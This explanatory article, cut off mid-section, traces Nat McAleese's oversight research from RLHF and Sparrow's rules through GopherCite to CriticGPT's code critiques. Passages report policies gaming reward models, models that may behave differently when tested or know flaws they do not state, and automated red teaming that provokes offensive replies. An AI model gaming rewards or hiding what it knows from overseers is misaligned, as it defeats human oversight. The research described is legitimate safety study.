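# Nat McAleese on AI-assisted oversight, from Sparrow to CriticGPT

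## Human feedback, its limits, and the idea of AI help for the judge

Nat McAleese is an AI researcher who worked first at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and then at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. At DeepMind he worked on the dialogue agent Sparrow and on using language models to test other language models. At OpenAI he managed the small team behind CriticGPT, a model that points out bugs in model-written code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT. In both places he worked on how people can judge a language model's answers, especially when they are too long or too expert to check easily. This matters because the usual way of training these models relies on people's judgements throughout.

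### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning adjusts a system's behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward. In an Atari game, the reward is the score. But nobody can write down a formula for a good summary, or for a well-scrambled egg, an example that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Instead, they estimated the formula from people's choices. They showed contractors (people paid to rate, write or review training data) two video clips of a simulated robot or a game, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and about an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

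With language models, written answers take the place of the clips. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF: training a model to produce the outputs that people rate highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the version that became the pattern for ChatGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, their paper on a model called InstructGPT. It runs as follows:

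1. Contractors write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 in this case). Ordinary training on these examples gives a first version of the policy, which is the model under training, seen as something that chooses outputs.
2. The policy produces several answers to the same prompt, and contractors rank them.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns from the rankings to predict how people would rate a new output.
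4. The policy answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts the policy towards answers that score higher.

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that averages a list of numbers. Answer A is three tidy lines, but it crashes if the list is empty. Answer B checks for an empty list first and looks a little clumsier. A contractor who notices the crash prefers B, and the reward model has to learn to give B the higher score. Christiano and colleagues connected scores to choices with a formula closely related to the one behind chess ratings. If r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, then

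P(a person prefers B to A) = exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Equal scores give a predicted 50% chance that the contractor prefers B, and a one-point lead for B raises it to 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices contractors made.

The method worked very well. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger but had not been trained this way. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to alignment research* that the method took about 20,000 hours of human labour and less than 2% of the computing used for GPT-3's original training.

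### What happens when the judge is wrong

None of the four steps refers to whether an answer is correct. The reward model is trained only on people's preferences, and those come from a fairly small number of people. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and acknowledged that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of those contractors and of the researchers instructing them, which is much narrower than "human values".

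Now suppose most contractors never think about empty lists, and they choose the tidy answer A 70% of the time. The scores that best fit these choices give A a lead of about 0.85 points, so in step 4 the policy moves towards buggy code that lacks the check.

Random errors do much less damage than a blind spot that contractors share. Christiano and colleagues allowed for random errors by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. Such errors favour neither answer, so the better one still comes out ahead with enough comparisons. Collecting ten times as many comparisons would not correct a shared blind spot, only produce a more precise estimate of the wrong preference. Further training then compounds the error, because PPO searches for whatever scores highest. If one answer in five left out the check when training began, nearly all of them may do so by the end. For this reason,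 McAleese and colleagues warned that strong optimisation against systematic flaws in human evaluation could produce dangerous policies.

Reward models are also a weak point because they copy human judgment imperfectly, and a policy can produce outputs that score well although no contractor would like them. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, called the reward model "just a vibe check" in a comment that Willison (2024) reposted, and added that RLHF cannot run for long before the policy starts to game the scores. Collecting new human comparisons is a reasonable remedy. Christiano and colleagues found that gathering feedback throughout training kept the policy from exploiting errors in the learned reward. But this remedy assumes that a person looking at the new outputs can see that they are bad, and if the original mistake was a human one, the contractor will make it again.

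RLHF was attractive because people can often recognise good work that they could not have produced themselves. That advantage shrinks as models improve. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which McAleese co-authored, reports that as ChatGPT became more accurate, its mistakes became subtler and the people comparing its answers found them harder to spot.

### Scalable oversight

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that help people judge AI output correctly even when it is too hard for them to judge unaided. Most proposals use one AI system to help a person check another. They rely on the help being easier to check than the original work, an assumption that Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) spelled out in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. This is often true of code, for example, since reading a whole program to find a bug may take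 an hour, whereas confirming a bug that someone has already pointed out may take a minute. But the help can also be hard to check. Saunders and colleagues gave the example of a plan for solving climate change, where checking the plan may require complex economics, and checking the economics may require predictions about the climate.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to train AI models in 2018. Two models argue for different answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the one that persuades the judge. They hoped that false claims would be harder to defend than to expose, so that a judge who could not settle the question alone could still follow the debate and see where one side's argument fails.

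Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modelling the same year. People first use RLHF to train models on small tasks that they can judge, then use those models to help judge a harder task, and repeat the process with increasingly hard tasks. OpenAI tried a variant on book summaries, in which a person who has no time to read the book can check its summary using summaries of the chapters.

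Critique is the simplest of these ideas. A critic model reads a question and an answer and writes out what is wrong with the answer, and the person then decides whether the criticism is fair. This requires neither an opposing debater nor layers of assistants, though the critic can be the first layer, since another model could criticise it.

Leike is the main link between these ideas and McAleese's later work. He spent four years at DeepMind working on RLHF and recursive reward modelling before joining OpenAI in early 2021 (Filan 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*). He is an author of both the 2022 critique experiment and the CriticGPT paper.

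### The 2022 experiment with summaries

Saunders and colleagues published their experiment in June 2022. McAleese was not an author, but he and his co-authors later named it the closest predecessor to CriticGPT. The experiment used models that were weak by today's standards, and Saunders and colleagues thought that models had only recently grown large enough to criticise realistic work at all.

They chose a modest task, summarising one aspect of a short text. In one example, the text is a story about a quiet king who does all the work himself, and the question is about its setting. The model answers that the story is set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game, as the mention of "Minecraft Steve" at the end shows. Contractors wrote more than 6,000 such questions and summaries. They also critiqued the model's summaries and judged whether its own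 critiques were helpful. Supervised training on these examples, without reinforcement learning, produced a single model that could both write and criticise summaries. Using one model for both jobs meant that the critic had at least as much knowledge as the writer.

To test whether the model's critiques helped, the researchers asked contractors to list every fault they could find in a summary. Some contractors worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques, ranked by how helpful the model scored them, and could adopt any of them with a click and edit the wording. The summaries were of three kinds: those written by the model, those written honestly by a contractor, and those in which the same contractor deliberately included a fault that was hard to detect.

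Contractors who were shown critiques found about 50% more faults. On the model's own summaries, people working alone found something wrong in 54% of cases and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With critiques, they found something wrong in 78% of cases, and the average rating fell to 4.9. The drop in ratings matters more for RLHF, because a reward model learns from ratings.

The increase in faults found might just reflect credulity, since contractors who see a list of critiques may accept bad ones, and they edited only 15% of those they adopted. The deliberately misleading summaries offered a check, because the people who wrote them knew what the hidden fault was. Contractors found it 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with help. The difference is about two and a half times its margin of error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. These writers also judged whether each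 complaint was valid, and they accepted 73% of the complaints made without help and 71% of those made with it. On this evidence, the critiques helped people make more valid complaints without making them noticeably more gullible.

Still, the result has limits. Most of the additional faults were minor, typically something the summary had left out. The task was also not hard. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a short account of the same work, acknowledges that a person can evaluate one of these summaries in about ten minutes, so the experiment could not show that critiques help on tasks that people cannot judge well alone. The researchers also did not train a new summariser on the assisted ratings to see whether it wrote better summaries, which would have tested the idea fully.

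Saunders and colleagues' results on model size were more encouraging. They compared five models and found that the larger ones wrote more helpful critiques of their own work, even though better models write summaries with fewer and subtler faults. If the trend had gone the other way, critics would have become less useful just as people came to need them more. They were careful not to call the trend a law, since results on their artificial test problems were less consistent. Even their best critic was still clearly less helpful than a human one.

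### Detecting a flaw and explaining it

A model can also judge an answer without giving reasons. If it is asked only whether a summary contains a flaw, it returns a probability of "yes". When that probability is high but the model cannot produce a complaint that a person can check, the person must either trust the verdict or ignore it. Saunders and colleagues therefore wanted to know how much a model could detect but not explain.

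They measured this by taking two of the model's answers to the same question and choosing the better one in two ways. The first method used the model's yes-or-no score. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, people judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the fault was, and the answer with the less serious fault won. If the yes-or-no score picks out better answers than the critiques do, the model detects more than it explains.

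On summaries, the bare score did better than critiques, and the gap was about as wide for the largest model as for the smallest. The same gap appeared on a type of logic puzzle, but critiques did better on six-digit addition and a multiple-choice reading test. OpenAI interpreted the summary result to mean that models know about some problems that they "can't or don't articulate", which would be a serious problem for anyone supervising a model that might try to mislead them.

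That reading is plausible, but the measurement does not prove it. The paper notes that a model might recognise a particular contractor's writing style and guess that the summary is faulty because that person's summaries often are. There would then be no hidden explanation to extract, because the model would not have noticed any fault in the summary itself.

McAleese and colleagues returned to the question in 2024, using code. They trained models to classify whether a program contained a deliberately inserted bug, and expected these classifiers to show the gap between what their critics could detect and what they reported. But the ability to classify bugs turned out to be only loosely related to the ability to critique code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. The group tentatively concluded that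 training a classifier is not enough to elicit a model's knowledge, and left the size of the gap as an open question.

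## DeepMind, 2022: language models as testers, and the Sparrow dialogue agent

In February 2022, four months before Saunders and colleagues published their critique experiment, a DeepMind group that included McAleese tried to automate much of the work of testing a chatbot. Companies often red team a model before release, which means deliberately trying to make it fail to find its faults. People who do this by hand find only the failures they think to look for and have time to provoke. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had another language model write the questions.

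### Language models as testers

Their procedure has three steps:

1. A language model writes a large number of questions.
2. The target, which is the chatbot under test, answers them.
3. A classifier, a model trained to recognise offensive text, flags the harmful replies.

The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also generated the questions. The classifier was a much smaller version of Gopher, trained on conversations in which paid testers had tried to provoke chatbots.

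Gopher first generated half a million questions that might open a conversation, with no instruction to be provocative. The classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7%, as offensive. Only 2.3% of these questions were offensive themselves, compared with 36% of a set written by paid testers. So the method could find offensive replies to fairly ordinary questions, which someone trying to provoke the chatbot might never ask.

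The researchers then trained the question writer by reinforcement learning, using the classifier's score as the reward. Its new questions drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", so most of them targeted the same weakness. Fixing that weakness might sharply lower the failure rate while leaving most of the chatbot's other faults in place.

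Perez and colleagues controlled this trade-off between difficulty and variety by penalizing the model for drifting from its original way of writing. The 40% figure came from the weakest penalty they tried. With a stronger one, the questions were about as difficult and varied as those the paid testers had written. No method was best on both measures, so they recommended a mixture, with varied questions for broader coverage and difficult ones to imitate hostile users.

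All these figures depend on the classifier, since a reply counts as "offensive" here if the classifier predicted that it was. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies, those errors would account for nearly 5,000 of the 18,444 failures. People can remove false alarms by reading the flagged replies, but nobody reads the replies that the classifier passes, so a kind of harm it cannot recognise goes unnoticed. Lowering the threshold catches more of these cases but also produces more false alarms.

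Some harms can be detected without a trained classifier. The researchers checked whether the chatbot was leaking its training data by searching its replies for any run of 13 words that also appeared in that data, and found 1,709 such replies. A simple pattern search found phone numbers in 3,206 of 100,000 replies to another set of questions. Someone still had to look at the context, because the chatbot sometimes gave a helpline number correctly and sometimes gave a hospital's number as its own.

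McAleese had a supporting role in this project. According to the paper's list of contributions, he and others designed and wrote the reinforcement learning code, and he helped run experiments and gave feedback on the research throughout.

Developers still divide the work in much the same way. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free set of testing tools. An "auditor" model simulates situations for the model under test, and a "judge" model scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic has used Petri to assess each of its Claude models since Sonnet 4.5. A newer problem is that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, so Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the scenarios more realistic. Anthropic has since handed the project to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian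 Labs*, 2026).

### Quotations that a rater can check

Telling whether a factual answer is true is much harder than spotting an insult, which a classifier can do. A contractor who does not know the answer must either look it up, which is slow, or go by how convincing it sounds. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained a model, GopherCite, to support each answer with a quotation that the contractor could check. McAleese, the last author, proposed the approach with Vladimir Mikulik and supervised the project with Geoffrey Irving, one of the originators of debate.

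GopherCite sends the user's question to Google Search, reads the pages that come back, and writes an answer followed by a passage from one of them. While the model is quoting, the software restricts it to text from the page, so it cannot invent the quotation. LaMDA, a Google dialogue model of the time, gave only a link, so readers had to find the relevant sentence themselves.

Contractors saw two answers to a question, each with its quotation. They judged an answer "plausible" if it was a reasonable reply to the question, and "supported" if the quotation alone was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They then chose the answer they preferred. About 33,000 of these comparisons trained a reward model, which received the same short quotation as the contractors, not the full page.

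On short factual questions, GopherCite's first attempt was both plausible and supported about 50% of the time. When it wrote 64 answers and the reward model picked the best, the figure rose to 80%, close to the 84% for reference answers prepared by people. On questions from a Reddit forum that asked for longer explanations, the best version reached 67%. When GopherCite replied "I don't know" to the 30% of questions on which the reward model scored its answers lowest, these figures rose to more than 90% and 80% respectively.

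Reinforcement learning improved the model's first attempt, but on the short questions it did not help when the reward model chose from 64 answers. The result was 75% with reinforcement learning and 80% without it, a difference within the margin of error. Menick and colleagues suggested that training had made the answers more alike, so the reward model had less to choose from. The question writer in the red-teaming experiment had lost variety in a similar way.

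### How Sparrow was trained

DeepMind announced Sparrow in September 2022. It brought quotations into a conversation and added written rules. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes the system, and McAleese was one of its four equal first authors. The team started with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and gave it a written prompt on how to behave in a dialogue.

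The team wrote 23 rules. Some banned threats, insults and stereotypes, one banned financial advice, and another told the agent not to pretend to be human. They drew on earlier research into harmful language and on advice from experts. Contractors then did two kinds of work:

- **Choosing the best reply.** They saw several possible replies to the same message and picked the one they liked most. Some replies came with evidence from a web search and some without, so these choices also showed when evidence was worth including.
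- **Trying to break a rule.** They received one rule and tried to make the agent break it during a conversation. Contractors then judged whether it had.

Each kind of work trained its own reward model. The preference model predicted which reply people would choose, while the rule model took a conversation and a rule as input and estimated the probability that the agent had broken the rule. Keeping them separate makes sense because a reply can be useful and still break a rule. For example, someone asking about a symptom may well prefer a confident diagnosis, but Sparrow was supposed to decline such questions.

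Both models guided reinforcement learning and also chose between replies while Sparrow was running. The strongest version of Sparrow wrote eight candidate replies to each message, including some based on search results, and sent the one with the best combined score. If the search results were poor, a reply without evidence could score highest.

### What the tests found

When contractors asked Sparrow a factual question, they judged that it gave a plausible answer and supported it with evidence 78% of the time. DeepMind called this a big improvement over the baseline models in *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022). When they tried to make it break a rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. The original prompted model broke the rules about three times as often.

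Adapting the quotation method to conversation did not seem to make answers much worse. On GopherCite's own test questions, Sparrow's answers were plausible and supported 54% of the time, compared with 59% for GopherCite, a difference within the margin of error. Contractors preferred Sparrow's answers in 63% of direct comparisons, even though GopherCite was four times larger and could choose from 16 answers instead of four.

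An answer can be supported without being correct, so some of the researchers checked a smaller sample themselves. They collected 100 ordinary conversations with Sparrow and 100 with the original model, which had no access to search, and compared the claims with outside sources. They rated 82% of Sparrow's replies true or mostly true, compared with 63% for the original model. This is encouraging, but the team was rating its own system, and the contractors had not been trying to get false answers, which the researchers acknowledged were easy to find for anyone looking for them.

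Contractors also trusted Sparrow more, rating it trustworthy or very trustworthy after 69% of these conversations, compared with 54% for the original model. But they gave one rating for each whole conversation, so the result does not show whether the evidence helped them tell Sparrow's true answers from its false ones, which a person overseeing a model would need to do.

DeepMind did not release Sparrow as a product. VentureBeat reported at the time that Irving described it as a proof of concept, not ready to deploy.

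### Why ask about one rule at a time?

To see what the separate rules added over simply asking contractors whether a reply was harmful, the team collected 1,078 conversations with the original model. In half of them, contractors tried to make the model break a particular rule, and in the other half they tried to make it say anything harmful. Other contractors then judged every conversation against all the rules, including a general one against harmful statements.

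Specific rules made the judges more consistent. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.53 when contractors judged particular rules and the researchers combined the answers, and 0.37 when contractors judged general harmfulness in the same conversations. Naming a rule also directed people to problems they would otherwise have missed. Few people given the general task tried to get financial advice, even though the instructions listed it as an example of harm.

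A rule model also needed less data than a general classifier. The test measured how often each gave a higher risk score to a conversation that broke a rule than to one that did not, so guessing would score 50%. The general classifier scored 77% and the rule model 85%, or 81% when trained on half as many conversations as the classifier. Needing less data is useful when the people producing it have to read harmful text.

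McAleese was also the fourth of six authors on a November 2022 paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Asghari and colleagues). They added a small network to estimate which examples a language model was uncertain about for lack of training data. By labelling those examples first, they matched the results of ordinary training on standard language tests with half as many labels.

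A list of rules covers only what its writers thought of. At least 19 of 566 conversations aimed at general harm revealed problems outside Sparrow's specific rules, all involving misinformation or dangerous information. A general rule is therefore still useful for finding gaps in the list. DeepMind called its list preliminary and said a better one would need input from policymakers, social scientists and the people affected.

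Written rules have since become much longer documents, often called model specifications, and researchers now study their wording. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that more than 300,000 test questions had exposed thousands of contradictions or ambiguities in such documents. Sparrow's rules guided the contractors and the rule model, but models can now also be trained to understand their specifications. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that this training affects how well later alignment training carries over to new situations.

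### Biases that no single reply reveals

Contractors judge one conversation at a time, so even careful ones would miss a bias that appears only across many answers. For example, Sparrow would break its rule on stereotypes if it said that women make poor scientists, but each answer would pass if it hardly ever mentioned a woman when users asked for notable scientists.

The team tested for this with questions that a model can answer either in line with a stereotype or against it. A score of 0 means the model does both equally often, and 1 means it always follows the stereotype. On Winogender, a test of whom a pronoun refers to, reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.06 to 0.10, or from about 53 stereotyped answers in every 100 to 55.

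A second test, called BBQ, includes questions where the text does not give enough information and the right answer is "I don't know". The average bias score on these questions rose from 0.05 to 0.10. It rose in 10 of 11 categories, with larger increases for age, disability and physical appearance. Much of the rise came from Sparrow answering "I don't know" less often, and when it guessed, it tended towards the stereotype. This may be because people asked to choose the best reply favour a definite answer. The increases are small, but they show that training can make a model both better at following its rules and more biased.

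### The limits of evidence, and the case for debate

Quotations have a similar limitation, because a contractor sees only the passage that the model selected, and an answer can be supported by that passage but still be false. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract false answers. Contractors found 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22% were truthful and informative. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan.

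Clearer instructions might have helped, since the contractors' comments suggested they knew such answers were not literally true. But Menick and colleagues also saw a deeper problem, which was that requiring a model to quote something gives it an incentive to give the false answer, because hardly anyone publishes a page explaining that Red Bull does not make people grow wings. They saw problems with ordinary questions too. A model could cite one study and leave out several that failed to replicate it. And no short quotation can establish that no US president was ever an AI researcher, since that would take a list of every president's occupations.

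Sparrow had these limits and others. It used one short search extract at a time, so it could not combine several sources, and the team did not study whether the sources were trustworthy. A good quotation also does not show that the model is honest, because the model may have given its answer for a different reason. The team thought that honesty would require other tools, including methods for examining what happens inside a model.

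Menick and colleagues suggested debate as a way to deal with misleading quotations. An opposing model could produce the failed replications that the first model had left out. The claim about presidents would stand if the opponent could not name a counterexample. Debate moves the searching from the contractor to a model with an incentive to search hard. It helps less where society has no agreed answer, and they expected statistical claims to need something stronger.

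The Sparrow team chose dialogue partly to gain experience for a later project, in which people would discuss a model's behaviour with an AI system before judging it. One of the team's own conversations showed why people might need that help. A user looking for a boyfriend said they wanted someone kind and caring, like Sparrow. Sparrow replied that the user was looking for a man and that it was clearly not male. One researcher objected that the reply assumed the user was a woman, and another had to point out that it assumed only that the user wanted a boyfriend.

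## OpenAI, 2024: how CriticGPT was trained and what it found

OpenAI announced CriticGPT, a model in the GPT-4 family, on 27 June 2024. It reviewed Python code that ChatGPT had written in response to real requests. OpenAI trained it on people's ratings of critiques, using much the same RLHF steps as for ChatGPT, whereas the 2022 summary critic had learned by imitating critiques that people had written. CriticGPT remained a research system. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote that it shaped the methods behind OpenAI's later code reviewer but was unsuitable for practical use.

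Five people contributed equally to CriticGPT. McAleese managed the team, ran many of the early reinforcement learning experiments on small models, built the interface in which contractors edited and reviewed code, and wrote much of the paper. Rai (Michael Pokorny) produced the first results and designed the rating task. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe ran a large part of the data collection, Evgenia Nitishinskaya trained the critics, and Maja Trębacz devised the search procedure that chose between critiques. Jan Leike, the sixth author, led the wider Superalignment team and argued for working on code and planting bugs in it.

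Code suited the project because people can usually settle whether a reported bug is real, whereas the quality of a conversation is more a matter of opinion. Bugs in model-written code could also already cause damage. And OpenAI's main plan for alignment was to build an AI research assistant, which would write a lot of code that someone would have to check.

A CriticGPT critique quotes passages from the answer and comments on each. In one example, a user wants a function that opens a file only if it is inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's path starts with "/safedir". CriticGPT quoted that line and wrote that a folder with a similar name would get past the check. This is a real security hole, since the path of a file in "/safedir_old" also starts with "/safedir". But CriticGPT also wrote that opening files only for reading could create vulnerabilities.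 McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that it had overstated the problems other than the path check. Much of the project went into getting more comments that identified real problems without getting more exaggerated ones.

### Bugs inserted on purpose

For most of the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, a step called tampering, and then described each bug as if they had just caught it in a colleague's work. In the paper's example, a function should return a list of n empty lists, and the contractor changes it to return `[ [] ] * n`. The result looks right when printed, but Python has made a single empty list and referred to it n times, so adding an item to the first list adds it to all of them.

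To keep the bugs difficult, contractors ran an existing critic on the altered code and checked that it missed the bug at least once in three attempts. The team did not enforce this requirement strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both researchers and models to find. The team updated the critic twice, so contractors wrote many bugs to get past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early CriticGPT.

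OpenAI paid people to insert bugs into code, even though ChatGPT already made plenty of mistakes, because nobody knows for certain what is wrong with an ordinary answer. Suppose one critique warns about an obscure feature of a library and another complains about a missing check. A contractor may not be able to tell whether the first warning is true, whether both critiques missed something worse, or whether the code has any serious fault at all. The contractor may then prefer whichever critique is better written. If the contractor knows about a particular bug, they can at least check whether each critique mentions it.

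McAleese and colleagues checked this by having different contractors rate the same critiques. The contractors agreed much more about whether a critique mentioned the known bug than about whether it was comprehensive (missed no clear and severe fault) or contained a nitpick. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially for ordinary answers that had received low ratings. Agreement improved significantly when the code had an inserted bug and the contractors could read a description of it. Disagreement matters for training because a reward model can learn little from a pair of critiques when contractors differ on which is better.

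### From ratings to a trained critic

After inserting a bug, the contractor compared four critiques of the altered code. Models had written three of them, and the fourth was the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rated each one from 1 to 7 on several questions:

- Did it point out the inserted bug?
- Did it miss any other clear and severe problem?
- Did it contain a nitpick, meaning a complaint too small to be useful?
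- Did it contain a hallucinated bug, which the form called a "fake problem"?
- How concise was it?
- How good was it overall, compared with the others?

The separate questions were necessary because a critique can be good in one respect and bad in another. One critique might correctly describe a serious bug but add a false claim, while another makes two accurate but trivial points. Contractors also tended to give their own critiques higher scores than other people gave them, although they occasionally found a model's critique more helpful.

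The team trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, using all of these comparisons plus as many ordinary ChatGPT comparisons as their computing budget allowed. They then used PPO to train the critic against this reward model.

This made the critic more cautious, so it raised fewer problems, but a larger share of them were real. However, it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on ChatGPT's natural mistakes. McAleese and colleagues attributed this partly to the critic's caution and partly to the smaller amount of computing used to train it. They also found that it had learned to leave out many kinds of error that contractors rarely inserted, a drawback of training on artificial bugs.

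### A search that trades missed bugs against false ones

Trębacz's procedure, called Force Sampling Beam Search, makes the critic look harder when it is used, with no further training. The software forces the critic to quote a passage from the answer, so that it has to find something to comment on. The critic first writes four candidate critiques, and the reward model selects the best two. The critic then continues each of those in four different ways, highlighting another passage, and the reward model selects again. With four rounds in all, the first produces four candidates and the other three produce eight each:

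4 × [2 × (4 − 1) + 1] = 28 candidates

The final choice goes to the candidate with the highest value of

reward model score + bonus × number of highlighted passages

Suppose one critique scores 1.2 and highlights two passages, while another scores 0.9 and highlights five. The shorter critique wins without a bonus, but a bonus of 0.2 per passage brings the totals to 1.6 and 1.9, so the longer one wins. Raising the bonus produces longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more nitpicks and hallucinated bugs. The team tried four values and usually used one that gave about four highlighted passages per critique. Unless otherwise specified for a test, "CriticGPT" meant the trained critic combined with this search.

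Whoever runs the critic can change the balance without retraining it. The team did not know which balance was best, because testing each setting would have required a separate round of RLHF data collection, which was too expensive. The search also could not replace the training. When the team combined the search with ordinary ChatGPT, the critiques became more comprehensive but still contained too many spurious complaints.

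### Critics against contractors

The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who produced ChatGPT's training data. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. They could run the code, look things up and decline tasks, but declined only 4%. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them, and nobody rated their own.

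On code with inserted bugs, CriticGPT caught roughly 85% of the bugs, while the contractors caught about 25%. Ordinary ChatGPT also caught many more than the contractors did. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

These figures are striking because the contractors had spent most of an hour on each task. McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques to find out what had gone wrong. They thought the main reason was that contractors working alone made fewer comments. The second was that some did not know the Python libraries involved, and the third was that some of the bugs were very hard to spot. The researchers were sure that some people could outperform the critic, but these contractors were representative of those whose ratings trained ChatGPT, which makes them the more relevant comparison for RLHF.

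The test also favoured CriticGPT, because it had trained on bugs that contractors had inserted in the same way. Leike made this point in a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, saying that the critic was of course going to do well on them. The team also used inserted bugs to estimate how much the critic training helped. They compared critics of many sizes, the smallest built with about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's pre-training compute (the computing used for a model's initial training on text). Larger models missed fewer bugs, with or without the critic training. Extending the trend for ordinary ChatGPT suggested that it would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match the trained critic, even when the critic didn't use the search. This is a rough extrapolation, and it may also favour CriticGPT because it concerns inserted bugs only.

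Detected bugs are a fairer test. ChatGPT had made these mistakes by itself, and a contractor had caught them during ordinary rating work. They were less severe on average and easier for people to find, as one would expect of bugs a person had already found. CriticGPT's advantage was smaller on these bugs, but still clear.

| Comparison on detected bugs | How often raters preferred the first | 69% confidence interval |
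|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a contractor alone | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| A contractor with CriticGPT against a contractor alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

Ties counted as half a win for each side, so 50% would mean no preference. A 69% interval is narrower than the usual 95% one, but the 95% intervals for all three results would also be entirely above 50%.

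Two of the figures round to 63% and are easy to confuse. McAleese and colleagues wrote in their abstract that raters preferred model critiques to human ones 63% of the time. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's 63% of the time, partly because CriticGPT produced fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs. That reason does not explain why raters also preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human contractors', since the contractors made far fewer such complaints than either model.

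Leike noted in the same talk that the comparison with ChatGPT was somewhat unfair, since contractors had instructions about what a good critique should look like and ChatGPT did not follow them exactly. ChatGPT, however, had been trained with much more data and computing, so the team trained a version of it with amounts closer to the critic's. On detected bugs, the critic was more comprehensive than this version and made fewer spurious complaints, even without the search. Training on critiques of code with inserted bugs had therefore helped with natural bugs too, though part of the gain may still come from learning the style of critique the instructions described.

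### Contractors and the critic together

The team also tested contractors who had CriticGPT's help. It put the model's critique in each contractor's answer box for them to edit. Contractors often left comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added new ones.

Contractors wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques with CriticGPT's help than they did alone. These critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer false claims and nitpicks. This is what one would expect if people mostly removed the model's bad comments and seldom found bugs it had missed.

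For detected bugs, the researchers plotted how comprehensive the model's critiques were against how well they avoided spurious complaints at each search setting. Human-machine teams did better than any point on the resulting curve. Their advantage therefore didn't come just from shortening the critiques, which reduces false claims but which the search can do without a person. Instead of deleting comments at random, contractors could to some extent tell good comments from bad ones, and scalable oversight depends on that ability.

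Raters preferred the team of a contractor and CriticGPT to an unaided contractor in 60.4% of cases, and CriticGPT alone to an unaided contractor in 62.8%, a difference within the margin of error. Adding a person made the critiques more accurate but took more time. That extra time is worthwhile only if false claims do real harm to the training data.

### A second look at "flawless" answers

The team then tried the critic, without the search, on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code, so they differed from the critic's specialised training. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check, a second contractor reviewed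 "flawless" answers without critiques and gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of them.

The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, whereas the 6% comes from a second look at "flawless" answers in general, so the figures don't show that the critic quadrupled the number of faults found. If the critic flagged a quarter of 1,000 answers, contractors would confirm serious faults in 60 of those 250. Without critiques, they would also report 60, but would have to read all 1,000 answers. If the critic flagged more than a quarter, it would find more faults overall.

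Either way, the critic is useful for deciding where people should look. The team found that starting with the critiques their reward model scored highest raised the chance of finding a real problem and reduced hallucinated bugs. Some doubt remains because nobody had inserted these faults, so there was no record of the real ones to compare with. Some contractors may have lowered a rating because the critique sounded convincing.

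### Two experiments that went badly

The first failure was an attempt to train critics without tampering. Models trained only on comparisons of critiques of unmodified code did much worse on both inserted and detected bugs. The team used GPT-4 instead of contractors to score these models, and the results were poor enough that it did not report human ratings. McAleese and colleagues suspected that disagreement between raters had produced a worse reward model. The result on detected bugs is more surprising, because unmodified code resembles those cases more closely than tampered code does. It seems that knowing what the bug was mattered more for training than whether the bug occurred naturally.

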